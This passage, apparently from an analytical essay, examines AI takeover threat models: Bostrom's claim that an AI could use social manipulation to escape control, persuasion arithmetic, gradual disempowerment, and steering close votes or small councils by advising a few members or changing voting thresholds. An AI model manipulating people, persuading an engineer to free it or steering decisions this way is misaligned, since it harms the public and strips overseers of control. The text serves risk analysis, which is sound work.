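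The oracle argument therefore depends on the oracle's lack of incentive, which researchers could test. They could give an oracle many questions that each have several self-fulfilling answers and check whether its choices favour particular outcomes, such as more predictable ones. A consistent preference would lower confidence in the argument, while finding none would raise it only for the kinds of question tried.

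### Winning over a population by talk

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that might help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and encourage the courses of action it wants. An AI that lacks this skill at first but is good at AI research might be able to give itself better social skills, so weak persuasion by today's chatbots doesn't refute the claim.

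Sceptics reply that people have limited attention and durable attitudes. In the persuasion experiments, a 14-minute conversation moved people by 12.9 points, and tripling the number of claims seemed to add about 4. If that pattern continued, a 40-point shift would take nearly seven triplings, or about 400 hours of conversation per person. This rough calculation extrapolates far beyond the data and ignores how much of each shift fades. Rival persuaders would also compete for the same hours.

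However, someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour a day would reach four hundred hours in just over a year, and a better persuader might need far fewer claims. The important measure is how much lasting change an AI can produce per hour of a listener's attention, and the evidence on this so far favours the sceptics. Chatbots lost their lead over coached debaters once researchers limited them to roughly human length and speed, and saying more is less of an advantage when listeners have little time.

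Repeating that comparison with each new generation of models would test Bostrom's premise directly. If a model beat the best human persuaders by 10 points in the same number of words, and half of its effect remained a year later, the sceptical reply would be much weaker. If newer models kept only matching people under those limits, the reply would be stronger. Even then, it would apply only to plans that need mass support, and an AI might need to persuade only one engineer to escape human control.

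### Losing influence without a manipulator

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI planning it. People shape institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them to work, pay taxes and cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

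In the economy, this influence comes from work and spending. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Wages then shrink, and producers have less reason to make what former workers need.

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because an ideology has always needed living followers to spread it. One that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology alive. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes otherwise critical of the argument, accepts this point.

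Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue or similar income and can be less responsive to citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated security forces would need its citizens even less. Obvious remedies, such as replacing lost wages with a share of AI profits, may only create a new problem, because citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

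None of this requires a single optimizer that can control society. As an invented example, suppose firms with AI managers produce 10% of an economy's output and grow by 10% a year, while firms with human managers grow by 5%. The AI-managed share reaches 53% after 50 years and 92% after 100. Nobody in this example chooses that result or sets any input to bring it about. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

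However, a single optimizer could lead to the same outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives that an agent that has to protect human welfare would rationally cause a similar loss of human influence, even without competition or a misaligned goal. Preventing competition between AI systems would therefore not rule this out.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the feedback loops in such gradual scenarios only ever make things worse, as if people would watch their own decline without organizing against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. People also tend to resist what they feel threatens their freedom. Resistance and regulation would differ between the United States, China and Europe, which makes a uniform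 global outcome less likely.

This could matter a lot in the growth example. Suppose voters tax AI-managed firms more heavily as the firms expand, so that the firms' growth advantage shrinks to zero when they reach 30% of output. Their share then levels off at 30% instead of passing 90%.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect competition to punish firms and countries that hold back, and automated security forces to make protest less effective. Jedlička's examples also partly support them. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact.

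The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will resist while institutions still need them. Jedlička thinks they will, because fear of advanced AI may provoke a social upheaval before the technology arrives. But he concedes that a gradual decline could continue for years before that, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. In a footnote, he adds that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee upheavals, or even start them to steer a society.

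Other critics doubt that disempowerment could happen if AI systems did what their owners wanted, because people could then have AIs invest, campaign and create culture for them. They think it would require either misaligned AI or a few people taking power from the rest. Defenders reply that people who live on investments depend more on the state to protect their property, and that a government's AI might serve the institution instead of the people nominally in charge. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that readers often accept the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves.

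The central premise is that institutions become less responsive to people as they come to need people less. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would measure how far AI had spread, but not whether people still controlled it. A more direct test would compare similar agencies or industries before and after automation, and measure how often their decisions change when the public objects. The argument would be stronger if responsiveness fell as automation rose, and would lose its main support if responsiveness stayed the same.

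An earlier sign might come from people working with AI assistants. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human–AI teams before they compete with fully autonomous systems. If those teams win business but their work reflects human values less well than work done by people alone, the process could begin long before AI replaces everyone.

Evidence that people's influence was declining would not show that the loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step in a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence. Delegating decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back. Regular trials in which people try to resume control of an automated service would provide evidence about whether they still can.

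### Steering through a few people, or through none

An AI can steer a society without moving most of its people, so small effects on average opinion are less reassuring than sceptics often assume. The bridge measure, for example, needs only 41 more votes. Real margins can be far narrower as a share of the vote. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters had switched to his opponent, he would have lost.

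But nobody could have known beforehand that those votes would decide the election. Suppose polls put a measure at 49%, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 3 points. The measure has a 37% chance of passing. A campaign that adds one point raises that chance to 50%, but if the polls stand at 40%, the same campaign leaves it below 1%. An optimizer with a small effect can therefore substantially raise its chance of winning a close race, but it can't guarantee the result.

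Decisions by small groups can require much less persuasion. Suppose that a council of nine decides on the bridge, with four members in favour and five against. If each opponent independently follows an assistant's advice with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of them switches is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

In the public vote, the same reliance among the 400 users would change the votes of only about 22 opponents, and the measure would fail. The council is harder to steer if its members react alike, for example because they all discuss the advice with the same lawyer. In the extreme case, either all of them switch or none do, and the chance of success falls to 10%.

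Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Even the rentier states they describe need the loyalty of elites and the military, so a small group can matter in an autocracy too. But officials may be harder to persuade than the public, since they have expert staff, hear rival advice and have to defend their decisions. The persuasion experiments mostly tested ordinary citizens. A better experiment would randomly vary the advice officials receive on low-stakes decisions and record how often their decisions change.

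Some interventions can get a proposal passed without changing anyone's opinion of it. If the council lowers the threshold for passing a measure to 45%, the bridge passes with its present 46%. A subsidy can also win votes without changing beliefs. An optimizer doesn't need to hold hundreds of conversations to make such changes, but it does need access to the people who set rules or prices, and obvious manipulation of the rules could provoke opposition.

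The results can also outlast the opinions that produced them. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, a single political decision that settled a conflict between railways with different track widths. Once companies have built lines and trains to one standard, changing it is expensive even if opinion shifts. Similarly, support for the bridge may fall back to 46% after the vote, but the town may have built it by then.

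The claim that steering requires a majority depends on the premise that outcomes follow what most people think. To test this premise in a given society, researchers could record how many people have to agree to each important decision, how close the votes usually are and how hard it is to reverse the result. Small effects on opinion would be less worrying if margins were wide and results were easy to reverse.

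### Unreachable states and harmful ones

A proof that a population is uncontrollable shows that there is at least one state an AI can't produce. It doesn't show that the AI can't cause harm, because harm rarely requires one exact state. In Chin and colleagues' framework, a goal can be a whole set of acceptable world states. If $R$ is the reachable set and $H$ the set of harmful states, safety from steering requires

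$$R \cap H = \varnothing,$$

meaning that the two sets have no state in common. Uncontrollability means only that $R$ leaves something out.

An AI can decide a vote with almost no control over the population's exact state. Suppose that the opinions of 1,000 residents are spread evenly from 0 to 92 and that a broadcast can raise them all by the same amount, up to 8 points. The AI can't change the difference between any two residents' opinions, so the states it can reach form a short line in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and almost every state is out of reach. But if residents vote yes whenever their support is above 50, the measure passes once the shift exceeds 4 points. The AI can therefore bring about a harmful result if the bridge is unsafe.

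If the broadcast could raise opinions by at most 3 points, the same calculation would prove that it couldn't get the measure passed. This would be a real safety result, but only for that channel and voting rule, because the AI might still advise the council or help draft a new threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki say of catastrophes in general that blocking one route lowers the risk from that route, but the others need separate examination.

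Whether a harmful state is permanent depends on a different reachable set, the states that people can still bring about after the harm. A town that regrets its bridge can close it as long as residents can still choose a council that will act on their wishes.
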